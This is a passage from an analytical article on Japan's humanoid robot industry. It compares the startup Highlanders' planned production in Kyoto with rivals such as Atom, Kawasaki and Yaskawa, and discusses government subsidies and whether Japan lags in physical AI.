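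| Panasonic | Start of humanoid production | 2029 |
| Atom | 200 robots in total, then sales | September 2029, then fiscal 2030 |
| Mitsubishi Electric | Humanoids working with machine tools | 2030 |
| Honda | Robot hand for manufacturing | Early 2030s |
| Kawasaki, Yaskawa | Humanoid development | No widely reported date for mass production |

Atom is the most useful comparison, because it is also a startup making a two-legged humanoid with five-fingered hands for factories and warehouses. It raised 3 billion yen within six months of its founding, according to a headline beside Yokoyama's profile of Highlanders. Yet it plans to have built only 200 robots by September 2029, as many as Kyoto would make in four working days. Atom also plans to earn money from fees for using its AI, help with trials and access to its data systems, according to its *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*.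 The few published results from factories favor Atom's pace, which suggests that Highlanders is being very optimistic rather than Atom very cautious.

Kawasaki and Yaskawa, two of Japan's big industrial robot makers, have moved more slowly towards a product. Kawasaki has shown versions of its Kaleido humanoid since 2017. Yaskawa bought Tokyo Robotics, a developer of research humanoids, in 2025. Later that year it agreed to work with the technology group SoftBank on physical AI, initially for office robots. Both companies already have factory customers and service engineers worldwide, so if humanoids turn out to be useful, Kawasaki and Yaskawa could enter the market late and still outsell a startup. But they also sell conventional robot arms, which gives them less reason to hurry.

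The government is supporting several of these efforts. NEDO's 13 AI projects include both Highlanders and Atom. The economy ministry's fiscal 2026 budget set aside about 387 billion yen for domestic AI models, data and physical AI, and in June a group of lawmakers gave the government new proposals to go with its AI robotics strategy, according to a seminar notice in Response.jp. Spreading money across competitors is sensible while nobody knows which design will work, but it could leave each with too little to build robots in large numbers.

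Subsidies for buyers might help Kyoto more than research funding would. Japan already pays small and medium-sized companies up to half the cost of approved labor-saving equipment. If N qualified, a buyer's price would fall from 10 million yen to 5 million, and the cost of a human-equivalent hour would fall from 2,700 yen to 2,200. For a factory with one shift, the hourly cost would fall from 3,700 yen to 2,700, just below the cost of an average worker. But paying half the price of 1,000 robots a month would cost the government 60 billion yen a year.

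### Is Japan behind in physical AI?

Masuoka believes that no Japanese company, by implication including Highlanders, can yet compete with the world's best in physical AI. Masuoka has an interest in saying so, because it strengthens the case for public money and domestic suppliers, but people without a stake in the company have reached similar conclusions about humanoids. The Fujitsu economist Jin Jianmin, in *加速する中国のヒューマノイドロボット戦略* (2026), describes a contest between the United States, which leads in AI, and China, which has government support and a strong supply chain. *大型六脚ロボットによる適応的行動獲得システムの開発*, a project report from Japan's information technology agency, IPA, describes Japan as well behind in putting humanoids and four-legged robots to practical use.

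According to the same IPA report, American and Chinese robots have begun to spread mainly in entertainment. Selling thousands of robots that dance or greet visitors gives a company experience in manufacturing robots, but much less in getting them to fit engine parts. American and Chinese companies probably have a smaller lead in factory work than in sales.

Mitsubishi Electric, one of Japan's largest automation companies, has invested in the Chinese humanoid startup Lumos. This is weak support for Masuoka's view, because Mitsubishi Electric invested through its Chinese subsidiary and wants the robots for factories in China, where a local partner makes sense anyway. Its reference to the short cycle of development and testing there is stronger evidence, because a Chinese company can try a robot in a factory, change the design and try again while a Japanese competitor is still arranging its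 first trial.

Masuoka's statement goes too far if physical AI includes factory arms that use cameras and learned software. Fanuc and Yaskawa are among the world's leading makers of industrial robots, and both are adding AI to machines that customers already trust. SoftBank agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for $5.4 billion, which would put another of the largest manufacturers under Japanese ownership. These companies have advantages that Highlanders lacks, including thousands of customers and decades of data on how joints wear out. But Masuoka is right about the kind of robot planned for Kyoto, because none of these companies has yet shown that it can sell a humanoid in large numbers.
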